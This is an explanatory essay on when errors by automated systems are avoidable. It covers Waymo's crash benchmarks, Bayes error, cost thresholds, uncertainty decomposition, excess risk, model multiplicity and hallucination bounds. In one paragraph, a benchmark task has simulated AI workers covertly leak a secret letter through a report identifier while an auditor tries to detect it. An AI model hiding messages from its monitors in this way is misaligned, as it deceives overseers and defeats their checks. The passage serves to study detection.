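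*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo makes its benchmark driver, NIEON, more or less careful by choosing its response time. Waymo uses a larger value of the response-time parameter *a* for conflicts with vehicles than for conflicts with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, so NIEON reacts faster to a pedestrian than to a car, other things being equal. This is sensible because pedestrians are easier to injure, but it also means Waymo sets the standard by which it judges its own cars.

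To compare the two drivers, Scanlon and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know what the work was for, reconstructed 91 of them. The researchers left out crashes that involved heavy vehicles, happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, or happened in places that had since changed too much, which reduced the set to 72. They then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software in place of one of the original drivers.

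In 16 simulations, the Waymo car had to respond to a conflict created by someone else's surprising behaviour. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions (75%). NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, prevented 10 (62.5%), made five less severe and had no effect on one. The researchers estimate that the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON reduced it by 84%. NIEON didn't do better than the software in any of the 16 simulations.

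A lead of two collisions out of 16, in one city and in the company's own simulator, is weak evidence about driving in general. But the study compares the two drivers event by event, which is what a judgment about a single error needs. A more important limitation is that NIEON copies whatever the Waymo car did until the conflict begins, including its speed, so that the comparison isolates the emergency response. The study can therefore show whether the car reacted as well as an attentive human would have from the same position, but not whether a careful human would have been going that fast.

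### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were queueing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth and ran between it and the large SUV in front, into the path of the Waymo car, which was coming the other way at 17 mph. She reported minor injuries.

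Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. A fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model". Waymo did not name the model or publish the response time behind this figure or a margin of error. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), a news report, identifies the model as the predecessor of the one Waymo introduced in June, which suggests it was NIEON. If so, the modeled human was also driving at 17 mph when the girl appeared.

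That assumption matters a great deal, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At constant deceleration, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping completely from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. Had the Waymo car been doing 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same spot, it would have stopped before reaching her. The imaginary human slowed from 17 to 14 mph, which takes 17² − 14² = 93, and would have stopped in that distance from a little under 10 mph. (In practice a slower driver has more room than this, because the car covers less ground before the brakes come on.)

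It is much less clear whether a careful driver would have been going slower. The collision happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph one, so 17 mph was within the limit there. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments earlier. This is plausible, since a car going 17 mph covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds. But the car had recently turned from a stop sign and may have been speeding up as it left the slower zone. The NTSB has not reported the car's speed in the 15-mph zone.

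Keeping to the speed limit is only part of driving carefully. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation five days after the collision to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. It noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A driver who saw all this might well have expected a child to run into the road, even without knowing that this girl would run out from behind that SUV. Passing 100 metres of parked and queueing cars at 10 mph instead of 17 takes about nine seconds longer. By Hand's formula that is a small burden, even though a fleet would have to slow down at many schools, on many mornings when no child runs out.

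Neither investigation has reported a conclusion. In March, the NTSB was still determining the probable cause, and Claims Journal's article of 9 November mentions the NHTSA investigation but gives no outcome. Waymo's figures, if right, show that the car's emergency braking was better than a careful human's would have been, but not that its speed was reasonable.

Waymo's newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD), may be able to address the question of speed. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. ReD simulates how a driver updates beliefs about what other people will do, copes with uncertainty about their intentions and chooses a manoeuvre. According to Waymo (2026), it can also represent a competent driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. The company's announcement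 gives no new figure for Santa Monica. Even if it did, a model of how attentive people behave would reproduce their habits. If most of them drive past schools at 17 mph, a court could still find that custom careless.

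## Errors that no rule could have avoided

Radiologists, rival products and attentive drivers are comparators that can be tested. Learning theory has a stricter comparator, the best possible rule for the same inputs. Even that rule makes mistakes if patients with identical X-rays have different conditions.

### The lowest possible error rate

Suppose that chest X-rays come in only three kinds. This table uses invented numbers for 1,000 patients.

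| X-ray | Patients | With cancer | Chance of cancer | Most accurate answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | Normal | 4 |
| Faint shadow | 160 | 8 | 5% | Normal | 8 |
| Distinct mass | 40 | 30 | 75% | Abnormal | 10 |

A rule has no way to tell one faint shadow from another. If it answers "normal" it is wrong about 8 of those 160 patients, and if it answers "abnormal" it is wrong about 152. Picking the likelier answer in every row gives 22 errors, or 2.2%, and no rule that has to answer every case can expect to do better. This is the Bayes-optimal rule, and its error rate is the Bayes error. If p(x) is the probability that a patient with X-ray x has the disease, then

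Bayes error = E[min{p(X), 1 − p(X)}],

the average over patients of the smaller of the two probabilities. Here it is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.16 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.022. A model that makes 30 errors per 1,000 has eight more than necessary, which learning theorists call its excess risk.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains simulated tasks for which p(x) is known exactly. In one of them, half of the AI workers leak a secret letter by writing it at a certain position in a report's 16-letter identifier. An auditor who finds the letter there should suspect a leak, but an innocent worker's random identifier also has it there one time in 26. Even the best possible rule therefore has an error rate of ½ × 1/26, or about 1.9%, which is called the Bayes error. Given 50 labelled examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a program that found this rule. The program still misjudged 11 of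 500 test reports, each time accusing an innocent worker whose identifier matched by chance and whose report could not be distinguished from a leaker's.

### When the most accurate answer is the wrong decision

The most accurate rule in the table clears everyone with a faint shadow, including eight people with cancer, because it counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each. If a miss costs c_FN and a false alarm costs c_FP, the reasoning behind the fire alarm applies to any patient whose chance of cancer is p. Flagging is better when

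p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

This threshold is usually credited to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, so clearing a patient with a 5% chance of cancer is the wrong decision, even though it is the answer most likely to be correct.

With that cost ratio, the hospital should flag the faint shadows as well as the masses. This produces 4 misses and 162 false alarms, 166 errors instead of 22. But if a false alarm costs 1, the total cost falls from 12 × 99 + 10 = 1,198 to 4 × 99 + 162 = 558. The better rule makes more than seven times as many errors and does less than half the harm. A maker who shows that its model's error rate is close to the Bayes error has therefore not shown that the model's decisions were reasonable. (How anyone arrives at a number like 99 is a separate problem.)

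Some researchers instead use the balanced error rate, which averages the share of sick patients missed and the share of healthy patients flagged. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) shows how to estimate its lowest possible value. In the table, that value is 13.2%, achieved by flagging both shadows and masses. A rule that flags nobody has a balanced error rate of 50%, although its plain error rate is 4.2%.

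The balanced error rate is an improvement for rare diseases, but it still involves a choice about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Here there are about 23 healthy patients for each sick one, so it treats a miss as about 23 times as bad. That ratio depends on how rare the disease is, regardless of how much harm a miss does.

### Estimating the Bayes error

Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true probability p(x), because we only observe whether each patient has cancer. One substitute is how much people disagree about the right label. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. It proposed using these labels to measure the "reasonableness" of a model's errors. Mistaking a cat for a dog is more forgivable if a third of the labellers did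 the same.

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimated the Bayes error from labels given by multiple people. If 45 of 50 people call a picture an animal, its estimated probability of being an animal is 0.9, and it contributes 0.1 to the average error. The method needs neither a model nor the pictures themselves, which is convenient for medical data.

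Ishida and colleagues divided the pictures into two classes in four different ways, and each time an image model called a Vision Transformer made fewer errors than the estimated minimum, which seemed impossible. They suspected that the model had overfitted to the test pictures, but its error was also below the estimate on a fresh set. Their explanation is that the original labels came from searches for full-size pictures, whereas the CIFAR-10H labellers saw only shrunken versions and were often unsure. When the researchers scored the model against labels drawn from those labellers, its error was equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

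The model also worked from the shrunken pictures, so the pixels must have contained the evidence even where people couldn't use it. Human disagreement measures how unsure people are, which may be a poor guide to what a machine could have got right. A court that treated this disagreement as a hard limit would excuse some errors that a good model avoids.

The method has given more ordinary results elsewhere. On small greyscale pictures of clothing, Ishida and colleagues estimated a Bayes error of 3.48%, against 3.85% for a standard network, which leaves little room for improvement. They also estimated the Bayes error for predicting whether ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, would accept a paper, and got between 6.8% (2017) and 9.6% (2022). Those figures apply only to predictions based on the reviewers' average score, so a person who had read the paper might do better.

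With few labellers, the estimate of unavoidable error is too low. If two people label a picture that is a toss-up between two classes, they agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, giving 0.5. The average estimate is 0.25, but the true value is 0.5. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved a much tighter limit on this bias. For CIFAR-10H, it is at most 0.276 percentage points, whereas the earlier limit of 55.7 points was too loose to be useful. Even 0.276 points is over five times the Vision Transformer's 0.05% error on the original labels.

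Underconfident labellers, by contrast, push the estimate too high. If they say 70% when they should say 95%, the task looks harder than it is. Calibration, which adjusts their answers until the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, may not fix this. Suppose half the patients are sick and the X-rays show clearly which half. A doctor who says "50%" for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated Bayes error is 50% when the true one is zero. Ushio and colleagues' remedy sorts the cases by stated probability, then finds the rising sequence of probabilities that best fits the outcomes. It needs one real outcome per case and labels that at least rank the cases correctly.

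Mistakes in the recorded answers, or labels, also make a task look harder. If a fraction ν of the labels are flipped at random, a Bayes error of β becomes β + ν(1 − 2β), so flipping 3% of them would raise the table's 2.2% to about 5.1%. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are right. A model that scored much higher than that would be reproducing the labellers' mistakes. The best model scores 86.13%, so label mistakes can't account for most of its errors, though the 97.1% estimate comes from one listener's judgment of 197 clips.

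*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) shows most clearly how much the choice of method matters. It studies a classifier that detects emotions in text. The share of the classifier's error estimated to be unavoidable is either 38% or practically 100%, depending on the estimator. Two expert witnesses could therefore honestly give a court opposite answers from the same data.

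### When failing to ask is the avoidable error

A Bayes error, even when known exactly, holds only for a particular set of inputs. Dai and colleagues also simulated companies that default when their cash and refinancing fall short of their debt payments, after a small random adjustment. If a lender's memo covers all eight relevant factors, the Bayes error is 2.6%. Leaving out the company's cash buffer raises it to 10.8%, and also leaving out how soon its loans fall due raises it to 16.7%. Without the random adjustment, the three figures would be 0%, 9.9% and 15.8%. Nearly all of the error that no rule could avoid with the shortest memo therefore comes from leaving out those two factors.

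More inputs don't always produce better answers. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that an extra feature can separate the classes but also leaves more empty space between the training examples. In Dai and colleagues' credit task, methods that learned from 50 examples fell furthest short of the best possible accuracy when the memo was most complete.

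Whether someone should have gathered another fact depends on its value of information. This is the expected cost of the best decision without the fact, minus the expected cost of the best decision with it. If the difference is larger than the cost of finding out, failing to find out is an avoidable mistake. (This is Hand's comparison of burden and expected loss, with a question or a test as the precaution.)

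Take 1,000 patients with clear X-rays, five of whom have cancer. Each has a 0.5% chance of cancer, which is below the 1% threshold, so a model that has only the image should clear them all. Each miss counts as 99 false alarms, so the five misses count as 495. Now suppose somebody asks each patient about smoking, coughing and weight loss. Thirty patients report all three, and three of those have cancer. Flagging the thirty causes 27 false alarms, and clearing the other 970 causes two misses, which together count as 27 + 198 = 225 false alarms. Asking therefore avoids the equivalent of 270 false alarms per 1,000 patients, or 0.27 per patient. If a false alarm means a needless CT scan, the hospital should ask unless asking a patient costs more than about a quarter of the price of a scan.

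Given these numbers, clearing the lifelong smoker was the best possible decision based on his X-ray, but the hospital could still have avoided the error with a short conversation.

The same question would be useless for patients with a distinct mass if even those without symptoms had, say, a 60% chance of cancer, because the hospital would flag them whatever they answered. Information is worth collecting only if it could change the decision.

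The calculation also has to use what people knew beforehand. Scanning all 1,000 patients with clear X-rays would have found all five cancers (assuming that CT misses none), but it would have caused 995 needless scans to avoid five misses that are together as bad as 495 needless scans. It was reasonable not to scan everybody, even though this left five people undiagnosed.

### The dispute over aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

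Many researchers divide uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from chance, and an epistemic part, which comes from ignorance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard survey. People often call the aleatoric part irreducible and the epistemic part reducible. If that were right, and if researchers could measure the two parts, they could fairly easily sort unavoidable errors from avoidable ones.

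A common way to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and compare their predictions. If ten models all give a patient a 50% chance of cancer, the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If five give 0% and five give 100%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty counts as epistemic because their predictions differ.

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) argues that the field's definitions of aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty contradict each other. Suppose a learner has ruled out all but two explanations, one implying that a patient is certainly sick and the other that the patient is certainly healthy. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if measured by how much the explanations disagree, but very low if measured by how many remain. Definitions also conflict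 when a straight-line model fits a curved relationship badly. Some researchers call the resulting error aleatoric because more data won't reduce it, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it. Similarly, a chatbot that lacks a detail can't reduce its uncertainty if it must answer immediately, but it may be able to if it can ask the user.

The measurements also have problems. The same article cites a study by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the aleatoric and epistemic scores had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested, so the two scores measured nearly the same thing. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies in which aleatoric scores were better than epistemic ones at spotting unfamiliar inputs, even though epistemic scores are the ones meant to detect them.

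Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty and its usual definition, uncertainty that shrinks with more training data, can't both be right. In an X-ray version of Young's example, a new scanner prints a mark on the images of either sick or healthy patients, depending on a setting nobody recorded. All the training images come from an old scanner, whose marks are random. More images from the old scanner would reveal nothing about the setting, but one labelled image from the new scanner would settle it. The usual measure counts this uncertainty as wholly epistemic, but none of it fits the definition, because more training data wouldn't reduce it.

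Young distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data would fix from ignorance that only data from a different source would fix. This helps in judging fault, because a maker who buys another million images from the same hospitals may have spent a lot of money without taking any effective precaution.

Young also shows that an observation can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Suppose someone tosses two coins out of sight, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the report, your uncertainty about the first coin is aleatoric because looking at the second would give you no information about it. The report leaves the chance of heads at 50%, but your uncertainty is now epistemic because looking at the second coin would reveal the first.

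Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the distinction between ignorance and chance, arguing that its alleged failures "are better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks" (quoted in Alamri, Caprio and Brown, *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, 2026). They seem partly right. Young's example shows that "reducible by more training data" is a bad definition of ignorance, but the scanner's setting is still a fact that someone could look up, and a fair coin toss is still chance.

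Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think that two categories are too few for everything researchers want to express. They start from decisions instead, asking how much loss someone should expect when acting on current beliefs and how far they should expect new data to reduce that loss. This expected reduction is close to the value of information, and it is probably the better thing to ask about when judging fault, because it requires saying which data someone could have obtained.

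The Bayes error is still well defined once the inputs are fixed, but the dispute undermines the idea of reading it off a model's own uncertainty scores. A high aleatoric uncertainty score for the smoker in the X-ray model's log is only weak evidence that no rule could have done better with his image, and it has no bearing on whether somebody should have asked about his cough.

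## Errors from the model class, the data and the computation

Most models do worse than the best possible rule for their inputs. If that rule has an error rate of 4% (the Bayes error) and a model has an error rate of 12%, the difference of eight percentage points is the model's excess risk. Better engineering could in principle have removed it, but whether anyone should have done so depends on where it came from.

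### Splitting the excess risk

Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide excess risk into three parts by comparing four rules. Let h* be the best rule of any kind, h_C the best rule in the hypothesis class, h_n the rule in the class that fits the n training examples best, and h̃ the rule that the training run actually returned. Then

L(h̃) − L(h*) = [L(h_C) − L(h*)] + [L(h_n) − L(h_C)] + [L(h̃) − L(h_n)],

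because the middle terms cancel. In order, the brackets are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error, and Bottou and Bousquet average each over the training sets that the learner might have drawn.

Suppose a model that looks for lung nodules has an error rate of 12%. The best possible rule would have an error rate of 4%, which is the Bayes error. The best rule in the model class would have a rate of 6%, so the approximation error is 2 points. The rule in the class that fits the limited training data best would have a rate of 9%, which adds 3 points of estimation error. Training stopped before finding that rule, which adds 3 points of optimization error.

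*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear case of approximation error. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of". It therefore gives "her mind" the same probability in both cases, and if the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Using more of the preceding words would solve this, but the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of words used.

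In practice, the maker can measure only the 12%. The 4%, 6% and 9% are estimates, and for a large network nobody can be sure of having found the rule that fits the training data best. (Optimization error can even be negative, since a rule that fits the training data less closely sometimes predicts better.)

### Who could have reduced each part

Three different organizations may have chosen the model class, collected the data and set the computing budget, for example if a hospital adapts one firm's network using images it bought from another. None of them could have reduced the 4% without giving the model more information about each patient.

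Suppose the model will read 30,000 X-rays in service, and an error costs 500 on average. Each percentage point of error then means 300 errors, which cost 150,000 in total. If longer training costs 30,000 and removes two percentage points of optimization error, it prevents 300,000 in losses. By Hand's formula, whoever set the computing budget should have paid for the longer training.

The case for more data is less clear. According to Bottou and Bousquet, the excess error typically shrinks at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Halving the 3 points of estimation error would save 225,000. Suppose the maker has 100,000 labelled X-rays and can buy more for 2 each. At the slower rate, it would need 300,000 more, which would cost 600,000. At the faster rate, it would need 100,000 more, which would cost 200,000, less than the saving. The maker may not know the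 rate until it has bought some of the data.

The designer could have chosen a larger class, which might have lowered the approximation error from 2 points to 1. But with more rules to choose among and the same limited data, the estimation error might have risen from 3 points to 3.5. Larger models also take longer to train, so with the same computing budget the optimization error might have risen from 3 points to 4. The total would then be 4 + 1 + 3.5 + 4 = 12.5%, slightly worse than before. With enough computation to bring the optimization error down to 1 point, the total would be 9.5%.

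A designer can't justify a small model by this trade-off alone, though. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that very large networks need not generalize badly, and that although the trade-off suggests learning should be impossible for some networks in practical use, it doesn't prove this.

Stopping early can be a sensible use of limited computing time. Suppose the maker has a million X-rays and enough computing time to process ten million images, counting repeats. Ordinary gradient descent goes through every image before adjusting the rule, so it makes ten adjustments. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the rule after each image, so it makes ten million cruder ones. The maker could also train thoroughly on 10,000 images and ignore the rest, which would nearly eliminate optimization error but could make the estimation error ten times as large. In Bottou and Bousquet's analysis,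 which covers fairly simple models, the stochastic method is the worst of those compared at fitting the training data precisely but gives the best predictions for the computing time used.

Unfinished training is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. But if the maker spent the whole budget on ten careful adjustments, many of the resulting errors were avoidable, because the same budget could have produced a better rule.

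### From the average to one patient

The parts are averages over all patients, so they don't show why the model missed the smoker's tumour. The smoker generally has to show that incomplete training was more likely than not the cause. Complete training would have lowered the error rate from 12% to 9%, but it could have prevented anywhere from 25% to 100% of the original errors, because the better rule might also make new ones. If it makes no new errors, the share is 25% and the smoker should lose. But if it corrects 7 of the 12 errors per 100 patients and makes 4 new ones, the share is 58% and the smoker should win.

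One way to find out more is to change something, retrain the model and compare the results for his X-ray. The easiest thing to change is the seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained a chest X-ray model 50 times on the same 78,468 images, changing only the order of the images. For one X-ray, the estimated risk of pneumonia ranged from the 48th to the 95th percentile of all the estimates. For nodules, the highest probability that the 50 models gave an X-ray was typically about 7.6 times the lowest. Yet the models were almost equally good on average. Given one X-ray with a nodule and one without, they scored the one with the nodule higher about 77% of the time, and nearly all were within about a percentage point of one another.

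Suppose a model is retrained 50 times on the same data with different random seeds, and 30 of the retrained models flag the smoker. The model class must then contain rules that flag him, and training on these data often finds one. This suggests that the miss was largely bad luck in training, provided that the 30 models don't flag similar healthy smokers just as often. If all 50 miss him, the cause could be the image, the model class or the data, but not the seed.

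Finding one retrained model that catches the tumour proves very little. If each of 50 retrained models independently has a 10% chance of flagging the patient, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will. An expert witness should report how many models they tried and what share flagged him.

Changing the training sample as well as the seed helps to separate bad luck from lack of data. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained models 100 times each on simulated patients with known risks. For patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, a small neural network trained on a new sample of 500 patients each time gave estimates spread over 49 percentage points, excluding the most extreme 5%. When the 500 patients stayed the same and only the seed changed, the spread was 14 points, little more than a quarter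 as large, although Miller and Blume describe the effects of seed and sample as comparable. With new samples of 5,000, the spread was about 15 points or less, so most of the instability came from having so few patients to learn from.

An estimate can vary without changing the decision. Miller and Blume also measure how often two retrained models disagree about whether a patient is above the treatment threshold. If 30 of 100 models put the patient above it and 70 below, 42% of pairs disagree. In real data on deaths after heart attacks, the estimates varied most for high-risk patients, many of whom were far enough above the 7% threshold that the decision stayed the same.

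A learner that returns the same bad rule every time shows no variation between runs but can still have a large estimation error. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) therefore describes variance and estimation error as similar but not identical.

Training a larger model is the obvious way to test for approximation error, but the results are harder to interpret. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical-imaging models in groups of 50. The models within each group differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Going from 5.3 million to 19.5 million parameters raised accuracy on retinal scans from 86.7% to 91.1%, but left it at about 83% on chest X-rays. The smaller X-ray model may already have been large enough. Or the larger one may have had a lower approximation error, but other sources of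 error offset the gain, since each X-ray model went through its training data only once.

All 50 models also made the same errors on some chest X-rays, which Lockfisch and colleagues attribute to biases that the models share. This is plausible, but the models would also all err together if the label was wrong or the disease left no trace on the image.

### Equally good models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models that perform about equally well give the same person different answers. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different answer from at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose answers could change if one competing model replaced the current one. In a dataset on reoffending among defendants, switching to a model 1% less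 accurate than the best could change the answer for over 17% of people, and 44% could get a different answer from some competing model.

Their simplest example, adapted here to X-rays, shows why the three-part split can't assign blame for individual errors. Suppose 100 patients fall into four groups of 25: those with neither of two signs, only the first, only the second, or both. Only patients with exactly one sign are sick. The class contains only rules that add or subtract points for each sign and compare the total with a threshold. Four rules tie for best, and each gets a different group wrong. A perfect rule exists outside the class, so the entire 25% error rate is approximation error. Yet for every patient, three of the four best rules give the right answer. The designer's choice of class made at least 25 wrong answers unavoidable, but which patients got them depended on which of the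 four rules was chosen.

Accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. When there are two possible answers, models disagree only if exactly one of them is wrong, so two models with 12% error rates can disagree about at most 24% of patients. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a finding that retrained models, if well calibrated as a group, disagree about as often as they are wrong. With a 12% error rate, both models would err on about 6% of patients, and each would err alone on about another 6%. If the maker had used another seed, about half the people harmed by one model's errors would have been spared, and about as many others would have been harmed instead.

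In Lockfisch and colleagues' main experiments, the 50 models disagreed on anywhere from 1.2% of images, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. By their main statistical test, all but two of the 1,000 models were as good as the best in their group. That test is lenient, and the breast ultrasound test set had only 156 images. A second test, which compares two models image by image, distinguished most models of one design from the best one at reading abdominal CT scans. A larger test set would probably show that some of these "equally valid" models are worse.

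Picking one of several models that really are equally good is not careless, because the maker can't know which will suit the smoker. But the maker can use several models together. Zech and colleagues found that averaging ten models cut the variation in predictions by almost 70%. Lockfisch and colleagues let groups of models answer only when they were unanimous, which generally made the answers more accurate and more stable but left some patients to a doctor. Neither method helps with errors that every model makes.

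A maker who looks only at average performance may see little reason to pay for averaging several models. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a study of pneumonia in children's X-rays, averaging three models improved a standard accuracy score by at most 0.014, and slightly lowered it for one of six designs. The main benefit of averaging is that a patient's result depends less on chance. The value of that is debatable, since doctors are inconsistent too. Zech and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists who reread abdominal CT scans disagreed with their own first reading 25% of the time.

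### When the computation would take too long

An image can contain evidence that no computer could use in the time available. For example, an early cancer might show only in how ten tiny regions relate to each other.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. Let V be the set of rules that an observer is able to use, each of which returns probabilities. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | X) that any rule f in V achieves, and H_V(Y) the lowest average without seeing X. The usable information is

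I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Suppose half the patients are sick. Without the image, the best forecast is 50% for everybody, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. If the best usable rule is always 90% sure and right nine times out of ten, H_V(Y | X) is 0.47 bits, so the usable information is 0.53 bits. If an unlimited computer could diagnose every patient with certainty from the same images, the images would contain 1 bit of information about the diagnosis, nearly half of which no usable rule could extract.

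In standard information theory, processing data can't add information about the answer, but it can increase the information that is usable. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which becomes easy to use once someone has decrypted it. An excuse based on computation can therefore stop being valid. If a researcher published which ten regions of the X-ray to check, any hospital could check them in an instant, and the maker of a model that still missed the cancer could no longer blame the amount of computation required.

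Whether an error is excusable also depends on who chose V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that data can contain a lot of information that a given family of rules can barely use because it is so tangled. If a maker attaches a very simple classifier to a network's summary of the image, the summary may contain information about the tumour that the classifier can't use. This is approximation error, and a slightly more complex classifier might have fixed it with little extra effort.

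The order of the data can also matter. Finzi and colleagues note that language models learn English better when the text runs forwards than backwards, although the total information is the same by the standard measure. Two learners may therefore learn different amounts from the same examples if the examples come in a different order.

Usable information can be measured for single cases, which looks promising for questions of fault. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that this measure can be negative, meaning that the model would have done better by ignoring the input. A negative value is not evidence of a bad model, because even the best possible rule can produce one. In the earlier table of 1,000 patients, 4.2% had cancer overall and 0.5% of those with clear X-rays did. For a cancer patient with a clear X-ray, the best possible rule therefore scores log₂(0.005 / 0.042), or about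 −3.1 bits.

Computing time also matters when the system is in use. Russell and Subramanian (1995) observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a chess program may be guaranteed to find the right move eventually and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They distinguish computable behavior, which some program eventually produces, from feasible behavior, which a program produces on time on a given machine. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program its machine can run, judged by average performance over the situations it will face.

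In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the answer is due after exactly ten seconds, the slowest procedure is best. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within those ten seconds, the slowest has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The five-second procedure has a 50% chance and an expected value of 0.25, so it is the right choice, even though it will sometimes give a wrong answer that two more seconds would have corrected.

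This seems a good model for a reasonable error, because it judges the program as a whole rather than its answer to one case. It has two weaknesses as a test of fault. First, the model takes the machine and the deadline as given, but someone chose them, and a screening programme that can run its X-rays overnight has no reason to allow only five seconds each. Second, usually nobody can identify the best program. Russell and Subramanian calculate that a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, and they don't know which plays the best chess. A court would have to settle for the best program people knew about.

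Sometimes more computation is an easy precaution against error. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter before answering and reliably got the correct answer, 1.

### Facts that appear only once

Limited computation can excuse a system for not knowing an answer more easily than for giving a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues note that "I don't know" is a valid reply to a request to decrypt a coded message. Their main result is about answers missing from the training data.

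A base model is a language model that has learned to imitate a large body of text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. It can't work out an unfamiliar birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern that would let it do so. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. So if questions about birthdays come up in the same proportions as in the text, roughly 20% will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing.

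If the model answered all of these with "I don't know", it would give that answer much more often than the writers it imitates, who mostly give a date when they mention a birthday. Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated if, roughly, the replies to which it assigns high probability are as common in the text as those probabilities imply. They show that a simple rescaling of an uncalibrated base model's probabilities would improve its imitation, so ordinary training pushes it towards calibration. A calibrated model therefore gives dates even for people it has no information about, and 364 out of 365 of those dates are wrong.

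With s for the share of training statements whose subject appears only once, N for the number of statements, E for the number of possible wrong answers and δ for the departure from calibration, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For s = 20%, E = 364, δ = 0 and 100 million statements, this lower bound is about 18%. For 100,000 statements it is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The birthdays seen only once matter because they indicate how many others are missing from the training data. The model doesn't have to get the once-seen birthdays wrong, since it can memorize them.

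The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not consider questions or "I don't know" replies. *Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions that people draw from the earlier paper. The first is that a calibrated model must make some false statements, and this holds only if the share of missing facts exceeds an error term. The second is that the rate of false statements roughly equals that share.

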